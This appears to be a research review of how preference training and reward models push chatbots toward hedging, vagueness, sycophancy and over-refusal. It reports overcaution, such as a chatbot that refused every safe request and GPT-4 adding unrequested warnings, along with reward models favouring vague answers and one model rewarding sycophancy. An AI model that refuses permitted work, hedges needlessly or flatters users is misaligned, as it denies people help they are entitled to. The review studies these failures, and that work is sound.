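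With hedged and direct answers too, the average log-odds can favor one kind while a count of wins favors the other. Suppose raters choose the hedged answer 55% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and only 10% of the time on the tenth. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −2.20 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.04. Hedged answers win on nine of the ten pairs but score slightly lower on average, because raters prefer the direct answer so strongly on the tenth.

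The argument assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores, so it can't rule out exaggeration by real reward models. Shapira and colleagues also prove a weaker result for reward models that fit imperfectly. If the probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model is wrong by an average of two percentage points, raters' average log-odds must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a gap in the same direction. A uniform 55% preference has log-odds of only 0.20, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the direction, though the reward model might still get it right. For preferences this slight, a small misfit in the reward model could matter as much as the raters' preference.

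To correct this, the researchers propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than its starting model, and prove that this penalty changes the trained chatbot as little as possible. They did not test this version, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. In the hedging example, the right penalty would be 0.20, equal to the gap, and would hold hedging at 30% for any β.

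The correction is harder to justify for hedging. Endorsing a false belief is a failure by definition, so a limit on it makes sense. But a person deciding whether to report a friend may need a caveat, and a penalty on all hedging would discourage useful caveats along with empty ones. There is also no reason to treat the starting model's 30% as the right amount, since it reflects how often the people who wrote the example answers happened to hedge.

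## What raters chose and what reward models learned from it

If raters preferred hedged answers, they should have chosen them more often. Several large sets of preference data are public, so researchers have been able to check. They have also shown the same pairs of answers to people and to reward models to see whether the models exaggerate people's preferences.

### Finding reasons in a record of choices

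A choice doesn't record the rater's reasons, so researchers have to infer them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, but a standard preference model treats Brown's earlier place in the alphabet as an equally plausible reason.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets for differences between answers that predicted which one people chose. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. For each remaining pair, they converted both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a simple neural network that breaks a complicated signal into a few recognizable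 parts, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features.

The researchers had a language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and describe how the answers differed, for example "refuses user's request". Another model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept only descriptions that matched the feature better than chance. They then estimated, after allowing for length, how much an answer's chance of winning changed when it had the feature and the other answer did not. A change of −14 points means roughly that the answer with the feature won 43% of the time and the other answer won 57%.

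The method finds correlations, so an answer with a particular feature may lose because of something else that often comes with it. The feature descriptions are also approximate. Their correlation with the features averaged 0.33 before the researchers discarded the poor ones.

### Hedged answers usually lost

The table shows the features most relevant to hedging. Chatbot Arena is a website where members of the public compare chatbots, and the Reddit data come from votes on human comments. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" dataset.

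| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refused the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Used cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Expressed uncertainty or deflected instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Avoided expressing emotions or moral judgments | −5 | 11% |
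| PRISM | Would not give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Expressed uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Asserted definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| PRISM | Used a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Avoided moral or political judgments and controversial topics | +8 | 12% |
| PRISM | Left out the arguments on both sides | 0 | 12% |
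| Community Alignment | Made the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gave a definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Used tentative language | +3 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gave a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |

Effects of a few points may be due to chance. The seventh dataset, Tulu, had no clear feature for hedging.

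On the whole, people rejected answers that withheld something. This is evidence against the idea that raters preferred hedging in general, but most of these features describe hedging in place of an answer. "Report it, unless you might be wrong about what you saw" gives an answer with a caveat, so it would probably not count as deflecting. The Arena feature comes closest to measuring hedging in general, and the cautious answer won only about 40% of the time. In the Community Alignment data, which contain a lot of everyday advice, people hardly cared whether an answer gave a definite recommendation or said that it depended on the person.

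Two features mention moral judgments in general, with conflicting results. In HH-RLHF, answers that avoided expressing emotions or moral judgments did slightly worse. In PRISM, answers that avoided moral or political judgments and controversial topics did better, winning about 54% of the time. But each feature combines moral judgments with other things. HH-RLHF's raters may have wanted sympathy rather than a verdict, and PRISM's participants may have objected to political judgments rather than moral ones.

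### Controversial topics in PRISM

PRISM is the most useful of these datasets for moral questions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) collected 8,011 live conversations between participants and 21 chatbots, focusing on values and controversies where they expected people to disagree. Participants often discussed topics such as abortion and religion.

Participants disliked answers at both extremes. An answer that asserted a definitive opinion won about 46% of the time against one that didn't, and an answer that declined to give any opinion won about 43%. Neutral discussion of religion did better than average (+9), as did answers about abortion that contained real information (+11). Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the chatbot to respond, but with the right amount of balance.

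The balance that participants rewarded seems to have been at least partly a matter of tone. Leaving out the arguments on both sides did not affect whether an answer was preferred, while a calm, nonpartisan tone helped. So a chatbot could have pleased many participants by discussing euthanasia calmly and informatively without setting out the case for and against it. However, a neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions raised the win rate by 5 points, while a feature with a nearly identical description, "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone", lowered it by 8. These results are hard to reconcile, and they show how much the interpretation depends on short labels. The second feature may have picked up answers that said little, which would explain the difference.

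PRISM is thus some evidence that raters preferred neutrality to firm opinions on public controversies. The preference was small, about 54 to 46, but strong optimization could still turn it into nearly uniform neutrality. PRISM is weaker evidence about private dilemmas like the one about the till.

### Anthropic's undefined "harmless"

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the HH-RLHF data to train a chatbot at Anthropic, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), HH-RLHF was the first open dataset built around helpfulness and harmlessness, goals that Meta later adopted for Llama 2 and Google for Gemini. Bai and colleagues wrote that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, so raters had to rely largely on their own understanding.

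These raters' choices only partly support the idea that vague instructions make raters cautious. Answers that went along with a violent or illegal request won only about 43% of the time against a refusal. But answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected also won only about 43% of the time. Raters seem to have treated caution about dangerous requests separately from vagueness about ordinary ones.

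The raters' dislike of uncertainty may have been reasonable. In a second run of the method, the matching feature described answers that expressed confusion or a lack of knowledge, a common failing of weak chatbots that has little to do with moral humility. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could still learn that all uncertainty is bad. They note that earlier research found that training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

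These features also explain the HH-RLHF choices poorly, achieving only 30% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% for Chatbot Arena and 77% for PRISM. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the same data, and all of them scored below 0.74 at predicting raters' choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the models extra information about length, refusals, toxicity and relevance raised the best score to 0.84, although each had only a weak effect on its own. Whether raters approved of a refusal evidently depended on the request and on how the chatbot worded the refusal.

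The finished chatbots did not fully reflect the raters' dislike of deflection. Anthropic (2023) described assistants trained with its later method, Constitutional AI, as "significantly less evasive", which implies that standard RLHF had left its assistants rather evasive. Training may have extended the raters' preference for refusing dangerous requests to harmless ones, even though raters didn't want evasiveness in general.

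### Could instructions explain the differences?

The datasets differ most on refusals. Chatbot Arena's users voted heavily against them, while raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF preferred them when a request was harmful. Instructions are one obvious explanation, because Anthropic asked for harmlessness and Arena lets its users vote for whatever they like. Another possible explanation is that Arena's users write the requests themselves. In the examples that Movva and colleagues print, people had asked for sexual or grotesque stories and chose the chatbot that wrote them. Even without instructions, paid raters might have been less annoyed by a refusal, since they would not have wanted the story.

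PRISM and Community Alignment provide a better comparison, because both gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values, yet the measured preferences still differed. In PRISM, answers came from 21 different chatbots and often differed in whether they engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt with deliberately different values, so they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended the traditional choice or the environmentally friendly one. Raters can only express a preference about hedging if they see answers that hedge to different degrees. If a developer's starting model always summarizes both sides, the developer will learn nothing about whether raters wanted a verdict, however clear the guidelines are.

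Reward models learn these preferences. Movva and colleagues trained one on the Arena data and tested it on safety questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time. It chose the safe answer only 8.9% of the time. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, it was right 46.2% of the time, and its other abilities hardly changed. How a reward model scores refusals can therefore depend on a small part of its data.

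### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether a reward model has exaggerated a preference, researchers need people and models to judge pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to create such pairs for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They defined vagueness as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

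For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to be vaguer, and then rewrote the vague version to be more specific at about the same length. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They made 100 pairs for each feature, asked three people to judge each pair, and took the majority's choice. Four reward models scored the same answers.

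The reward models scored the vaguer answer higher about 61% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues show the human rate only in a chart, but their other figures imply that it was far lower. The gap between models and people averaged 20.5 points across the five features, or 102.5 in total. Length and jargon account for 53 of those points and structure for almost none, which leaves about 50 for vagueness and sycophancy together. The researchers call the model and human rates for sycophancy similar. If those rates differed by less than 10 points, people chose the vaguer answer between about 11% and 21% of the time. Sampling error, typically around 10 points on each rate for 100 pairs, could not explain such a large gap between models and people.

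This is the best available evidence that reward models can favor noncommittal answers that people reject, but it doesn't transfer easily to moral advice. The questions were about research on language processing, such as how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. A vague answer to such a question is clearly worse. A both-sides answer about the till can still be specific, for example by explaining how the shop owner might react and what the friend could lose. Also, because the questions required expertise, the judges were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

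The rewriting may not have isolated vagueness completely either. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labeled topics, while the specific one is ordinary prose. Reward models favored more structured answers 89.5% of the time, so the vague answers may have succeeded partly because of their layout.

### What a 39.4% conflict means

Over all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This sounds like strong evidence of exaggeration, but a perfectly faithful reward model could produce a similar figure. Suppose that on every question 55% of people prefer the hedged answer. A faithful reward model gives that answer a slightly higher score every time, so it picks it in 100% of pairs. Three randomly chosen people, however, will produce a majority for the hedged answer only 57% of the time:

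0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.57

The model would then conflict with the majority in about 43% of pairs without having exaggerated anything.

For vagueness, the reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on about 57% of the pairs, and most of their majorities went against the vaguer answer. A faithful model would therefore have picked the vaguer answer much less than 61% of the time. For length, all three judges agreed on only about 16% of pairs, while three people flipping coins would agree on 25%. This comparison is rough because judges could also declare a tie, but a different group of judges could easily have reached different majorities. The reward models' conflict with this group over length is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the models.

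### Tracing the bias to the training data

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs to see how often each feature appeared in the answer that won. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The researchers argue that reward models turn such slight imbalances into much stronger preferences.

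The numbers for structure and jargon support this less clearly than one might expect.

| Feature | Won in the training data | Favored by reward models | Favored by new judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 65.5% | 89.5% | about the same as reward models |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models scored structured answers higher much more often than raters in the training data chose them, but the new judges chose them just as often as the models did. The gap from the training data therefore does not by itself show that the models exaggerated the raters' preference. In ordinary data, answers differ in many ways at once, and a better argument can outweigh a tidier layout. Once the rewriting had removed most other differences, people's preference for structure became stronger too. For jargon, the reward models were closer to the training data than to the new judges. They may have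 learned the original raters' choices fairly accurately, and the two groups may have had different tastes.

The evidence that reward models exaggerated raters' preferences is stronger for vagueness. In the training data, vagueness correlated with people's choices about as it did among the new judges, who disliked it. The reward models' preference for vagueness therefore can't be just a slight exaggeration of the raters' preference. It may have come from features that often accompany vagueness, such as broad coverage or a list of topics.

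Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models on 1,000 new examples in which the vague answer was the rejected one. This lowered the models' preference for vagueness by about 30 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 43. The result shows that new data can reduce the bias, but not that the original data caused it.

A developer can't avoid the problem by replacing the reward model with a chatbot that judges answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, and the chatbots also favored vague answers much more than people did.

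### Length and stated doubt

Length is the best-known example of a small preference that reward models exaggerate. Longer answers are often more complete, so raters choose them somewhat more often, and a reward model may learn to reward length itself. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues where the extra words added nothing, reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it only 33.7% of the time.

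However, the direction of the error can differ between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct answers to grade-school math questions, in versions averaging 171 and 477 words. An older model strongly favored the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for longer answers, penalized length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Some reward models could likewise favor hedging while others penalize it.

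All five models also gave lower scores to factual answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", which makes a general preference for hedging less likely. Reward models may instead favor some forms of hedging and penalize others. If a reward model gives high scores to broad coverage and low scores to admissions of doubt, a chatbot trained on those scores might learn to list considerations on both sides in a confident tone. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would fit the familiar style of moral answers better than a simple preference for humility would.

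Correcting one bias can also affect another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy about the same. If caveats are easy to cut, a developer who wants shorter answers may unintentionally get more direct moral answers too.

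### The missing test

None of these studies compares how people and reward models judge hedged and direct answers to moral questions, and perhaps no published study does. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied moral dilemmas with 450 participants, but asked them to choose between actions. Their results could still help in designing a better test, because preference models predicted people's choices more accurately when participants could correct the reasons the models had inferred.

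Researchers could start to test the gap with several hundred everyday dilemmas like the one about the till. For each, they would write a verdict for reporting, a verdict against it and a both-sides answer, all matched for length, tone and layout. They would also record raters' own views beforehand, so that they don't mistake disagreement with a verdict for a preference for hedging. They could then compare versions of each verdict with a single caveat added, since people may like caveats but dislike both-sides answers.

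The researchers would train a reward model on some of these choices and keep the rest for testing. They should compare the probability that the model gives to each choice with the share of raters who made it. Counting how often the model scores the hedged answer higher would make even a faithful model look extreme. Because the same raters would supply both the training and test choices, any gap would come from the reward model rather than from a difference in taste between two groups, which may have caused the gap for jargon.

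Suppose the reward model predicts that raters will choose the hedged answer 65% of the time, while the true share is 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about

n = (1.96 √(0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.65 − 0.55)² ≈ 183

independent choices. The 73 or so useful comparisons that InstructGPT's raters may have made would have been far too few. Comparing two groups of raters, for example with different guidelines, would take about 373 choices from each group, because both shares would then be uncertain.

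Choices are independent only if each comes from a different question and a different person. If ten people judge each question, and their choices on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of choices grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 512 choices on 52 questions. That would still be a small study for this field.

The researchers would also need to check the reward model's predictions on pairs unrelated to hedging. If it predicts 65% wherever the true share is 55%, its scores are too spread out in general. A gap that appears only for hedged answers would be much better evidence that the model exaggerated that preference.

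### When a rating expresses no settled preference

Any such comparison assumes that raters have preferences for the reward model to match. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that many form an opinion only when asked. Ghafouri and colleagues expect this to be most common with questions about values.

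Researchers looked for PRISM participants who had rated very similar exchanges more than once. In about 20% of 683 pairs of ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers consider this a non-attitude, meaning the person had no real preference and gave a number because the task required one.

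Another person rated a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" twice, giving it 87 and then 54. The researchers suspect a constructed preference, meaning that the rater formed it on the spot. The answer could seem admirably balanced or annoyingly evasive, depending on which came to mind. Raters make the same judgment about hedged moral answers, which suggests that some would reward and punish the same hedge at different times.

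Of the 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings reflect no real opinion. Rating one answer on a long scale is also harder to do consistently than choosing between two. The person who rated the Kanye answer 87 and 54 might have preferred it to a blunt "No" both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

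Inconsistent ratings did not cancel out in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

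When some raters have no real preference, it is harder to say what a faithful reward model should predict. Suppose 60% of choices favor the both-sides answer about the till, but half of all choices come from people who have no real preference and choose at random. The other half must then favor the both-sides answer 70% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6). A reward model that predicts 60% matches the recorded choices, but a prediction of 70%, which looks exaggerated, is closer to what people with a preference wanted.

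The people without a preference might instead favor whichever answer sounds more polite, and choose the both-sides answer 70% of the time. The people with a preference would then be evenly split. A reward model that predicts 60% would have accurately learned a preference for hedging that the people with a preference, as a group, do not have. A developer with only one choice per rater could not distinguish these situations, even with millions of raters.

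Asking the same raters again would help estimate how many had no preference. If raters without a preference choose at random and everyone else always makes the same choice, each rater without a preference has a 50% chance of changing their answer. A reversal rate of 20% would then imply that 40% of raters had no preference. Researchers could also swap the order of the answers and let raters say that they have no preference.

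Repetition can't fully solve the problem when people construct their preferences on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who picks an answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. A reward model could represent that preference accurately by matching how often the person chooses each answer across a range of contexts. But someone would still have to choose the contexts, and describing the hedged answers to raters as "balanced" or "evasive" might be enough to change the result.

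## What happened when developers changed the instructions or the safety data

Comparing reward models with people can reveal a gap but not its cause. Better evidence about causes comes from cases where someone changed the written rules, the safety data or the kind of training, and then measured how the chatbot behaved. In most of these cases, researchers counted refusals. A change in refusals is only indirect evidence about hedging, because a chatbot that answers the question about the till by summarizing both sides hasn't refused.

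### OpenAI blamed vague instructions

In the main text of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI writes that its models can behave in undesired ways after RLHF when the instructions to raters were underspecified, for example by refusing innocuous requests or "excessively hedging". In the system card, an attached document about the model's risks, OpenAI mentions underspecified instructions and excessive hedging side by side but doesn't clearly say that one caused the other.

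Mu and colleagues made the claim more directly a year later, giving the example of raters who favored answers that included a US suicide hotline number. These raters filled a gap in their instructions with their own assumption, but sending someone to the wrong hotline is a different mistake from hedging. Neither document describes an experiment in which raters judged the same answers under vague and then precise instructions. OpenAI's explanation is therefore an untested diagnosis, though it deserves some weight because OpenAI was in a good position to know what had gone wrong.

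For GPT-4, OpenAI added a second source of reward, a language model that sorted each answer into categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, prohibited content, or a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe. It also had models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 did not refuse the harmless versions.

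OpenAI also rewrote some of the raters' data that conflicted with the new rules, and weighted the new reward to overcome "undesired preferences" in the reward model. OpenAI does not say whether the raters shared those preferences, so this isn't evidence that the reward model exaggerated what the raters favored.

### Turning written rules into scores

Mu and colleagues describe a more developed version of this method. They first decided whether the chatbot should respond to each type of request with a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people who mention self-harm, or help. They then broke these policies down into 21 true-or-false statements, including "Response contains a short apology" and one about whether the answer criticizes the user's values.

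During training, a language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of the chatbot's answer. The chatbot's total reward is

reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is one of these probabilities, or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each request, including an ideal one, flawed ones and, for harmful requests, one with prohibited content. The penalty for each pair is

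max(0, 1 + worse answer's total − better answer's total)

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The researchers labeled only 518 answers by hand, to check and improve the prompts for the language model that did the grading.

The researchers compared three chatbots. The first learned only from ratings of helpfulness, the second also learned from human ratings of safety, and the third used the written rules instead of the human safety ratings. Members of their team then judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

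| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, 2ab / (a + b), which is low if either one is low. The chatbot trained on human safety ratings never produced unsafe content, but it refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the one trained on rules and 2% for the one trained only to be helpful. Its combined score was lower by more than chance can explain. The chatbot trained on rules scored only 1.3 points higher than the one trained only to be helpful, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 on the two scores, so that difference could easily be chance.

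The raters had labeled similar requests for several months and had detailed guidelines for scoring answers from 1 to 7. For example, a perfect refusal of a harmful request earned a 7, and a wordy one earned less. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a detailed policy, not precise rules with vague instructions. In the first, people apply the policy to examples, and a reward model must learn from their scores. In the second, a language model applies the policy directly to each new answer. The results suggest that a chatbot can become overcautious even when raters have detailed instructions.

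The rules could also correct an overly cautious reward model. Adding them to one trained on human safety ratings reduced a smaller chatbot's refusals of safe requests by about 16 percentage points.

### How a chatbot learned to refuse everything

The 15% figure comes from the researchers' second attempt with human ratings. After the first, the chatbot refused every safe request in their evaluation, although the raters had not wanted it to and the safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

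Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the answers that raters had compared. They had asked raters to collect varied answers to each request, but had not said how often these should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe requests came with a refusal as one of the bad answers. As a result, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. If each example counted equally, a reward model that ignored the request and noticed only whether an answer refused would learn a gap of

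ln 3 ≈ 1.10

in favor of refusing, or a predicted win rate of 75%.

The actual reward model did better than that, but on safe requests it gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. That was still enough for the chatbot to refuse every safe request, a real case of training turning a weak signal into uniform behavior. The researchers don't explain each step, but refusing may reliably earn a decent score when good answers score barely higher and flawed ones score lower.

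To fix the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50. Refusals of safe requests fell from 100% to about 15%, although the raters and their opinions had not changed. This is the clearest causal evidence in any of these cases, and it points to the makeup of the safety data, together with amplification. The instructions were also incomplete, but the missing part was about which answers to collect, not how to judge them.

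Something similar could happen with hedging. Suppose the training data includes many comparisons where raters preferred a both-sides answer about abortion, but few where they rejected one about a friend's theft, because nobody thought to include them. The reward model would probably treat the two kinds of question alike, even if every rater would have preferred a verdict on the theft.

### More safety data, more false refusals

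Touvron and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of the amount of safety data more directly. They trained versions of Llama 2 with different amounts, from none to all of about 100,000 examples, while keeping the amount of helpfulness data the same. As the amount of safety data increased, false refusals rose from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that looked dangerous. On ordinary requests for help, they never exceeded 0.05%.

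The 12-point increase is unlikely to be chance, since its standard error would be about 4 points if the two versions had been tested on separate samples of 210 prompts. It supports the idea that safety training also makes a model more cautious about requests that only resemble dangerous ones. But the version with no safety data at this stage already refused 15% of the lookalike prompts, so more than half of the final rate must have come from something else, such as the example answers, the helpfulness data or the original training text.

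Mu and colleagues found a related trade-off in the data used to train the chatbot itself. When they increased the share of requests that called for refusal, relative to safe ones, the chatbot became safer but also refused more safe requests. A developer can therefore make a chatbot more or less cautious without changing the raters' instructions.

Whether this matters for moral questions depends on which of Meta's sets they resemble. The question about the till mentions theft, but most people would see it as an ordinary request for advice, and asking whether to keep a promise to visit an aunt would look even more ordinary. If refusals of moral questions followed the same pattern as the second set, safety data would explain almost none of them.

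Some moral questions probably belong with the lookalikes. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* gave several chatbots dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Llama 2 clearly chose one of the two options in about 80% of 50,000 scenarios, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in about 95%, and Google's PaLM 2 in nearly all of them. Llama 2's failure rate of about 20% falls between Meta's 15% and 27%. That is consistent with treating the dilemmas as lookalikes, since they are full of deaths, but an answer could also fail to count as a clear choice for other reasons, such as muddled wording.

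A better test would give versions of Llama 2 trained with different amounts of safety data the same moral questions, some with alarming words and some without. Researchers would have to count caveats and both-sides answers separately from refusals.

### Fewer refusals, but still hedging

An example in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that a chatbot can stop refusing but keep hedging. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version of GPT-4 refused. The later version listed four options, including duty-free shops, but began by saying that it couldn't endorse smoking and ended by recommending that the user quit. OpenAI accurately presents this as a reduced refusal, but the user still gets two warnings they didn't ask for.

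Hedging can also appear in answers that should have been refusals. When asked how to create a bomb, the early version of GPT-4 began with "There is no definitive answer" and then listed general steps, so the hedge did not make the answer safer.

Mu and colleagues describe a user asking for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. The chatbot trained on human safety ratings refused, presumably because of the word "stealing". The chatbot trained on rules replied that there was no "perfect" strategy and that success depended on various factors. The researchers classed this as an ideal answer, and it may well be, because the user asked for perfection. The chatbot trained only to be helpful also said that success depended on various factors. In this example, safety training explains the refusal but isn't needed to explain the hedging.

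For safe requests, no rule directly rewarded or punished disclaimers. When people mentioned self-harm, the rules favored disclaimers and discouraged both specific solutions and urgent language such as "You must do this immediately." This is a written request for cautious advice, but it covers only a small and unusual group of conversations.

One rule did apply to every type of request. It marked an answer as undesirable if the chatbot claimed to have human emotions, personal experiences or personal opinions. The researchers' example is a chatbot saying it is "really bummed" by the user's news, so they may mainly have wanted to stop chatbots from pretending to be human. Applied strictly, the rule would penalize "In my opinion, you should report your friend" but not "You should report your friend". A chatbot that had learned to avoid opinions might still have trouble distinguishing between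 the two.

After its changes to refusals, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 "still displays a tendency to hedge in its responses". It reported that GPT-4 produced prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed policy on sensitive requests 29% more often. It gave no figure for hedging, so it is unclear whether the new rules reduced it.

OpenAI also wanted some hedging, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists "hedging language within the model" among its protections against overreliance, which means trusting a chatbot too much. This supports the simplest explanation, that the developer asked for hedging, although OpenAI was concerned about factual errors and not moral advice. OpenAI reports that the protection may have backfired. In some of its early studies, users seemed to trust the model more because it sounded careful, and OpenAI feared that they would pay less attention to the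 hedges over time.

### Moral choices before and after chat training

Another way to look for causes is to compare a chatbot with the model it was made from. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this for moral choices in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. They studied omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, and yes–no bias, a tendency to give one of those answers however the question is worded.

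404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of being on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The researchers tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The chatbots tended to contradict themselves by answering "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people also show omission bias, though less strongly than the chatbots, and they don't share the systematic yes–no bias.

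To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama 3.1 with the model before chat training. The chat version had both biases and the earlier model had neither. They also found neither bias in Centaur, a version of Llama given extra training to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots, and the Centaur results suggest that not every kind of extra training produces them.

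This is good evidence that chat training can change moral answers, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible, because the example answers, comparisons and safety data all changed at once. The yes–no bias is hard to explain as a copy of raters' own moral judgments, since people don't have it. One guess is that it comes from safety training, where "no" is so often the right response to a request. Another is that raters found a "no" more responsible when reading someone else's question.

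The biases also differ from hedging. Suppose the chatbot says no when someone asks whether to report the friend, and also says no when asked whether to keep quiet. Each answer is direct, so a person who asked only once would have no reason to think the chatbot indecisive. Both habits may involve reluctance to approve an action. A both-sides answer about the till may also leave things as they are.

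Tests that require a choice can hide hedging. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet sometimes replied to a dilemma by saying that, as AI systems, they had no personal feelings or moral preferences. The researchers then asked again for one of the available options and recorded the choice.

OpenAI tested GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions before and after RLHF and related training. Before the training, the probability the model gave to its answers closely matched how often they were right. Afterward, the match was much worse. OpenAI measured internal probabilities rather than hedging words, and the questions had correct answers, unlike most moral dilemmas. The result still bears on whether hedging is honest, because a chatbot with less accurate confidence has less to go on when deciding which of its answers need a caveat.

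### Labels that went against the written principles

A clear instruction may also fail to influence the choices it was meant to guide. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude explicitly discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned that constitution into 329 criteria, each describing one behavior, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments.

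Three smaller models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, then served as raters. Each model read the full constitution and several answers to a question, picked the answer that best fit the constitution, and repeated this with the remaining answers until it had ranked them all. The researchers fitted a reward model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its ratings on the 89 criteria, so anyone can see whether a behavior raises or lowers the score.

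To measure sycophancy, the researchers removed the user's opinion from the question, obtained a new answer, and checked whether the original had moved toward what the user wanted to hear. They didn't rely on whether an answer sounded flattering, since praise may be deserved. The weight for sycophancy should have been negative. It was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen, and positive for Gemma. Gemma's choices had rewarded sycophancy even though the text it was given discouraged it.

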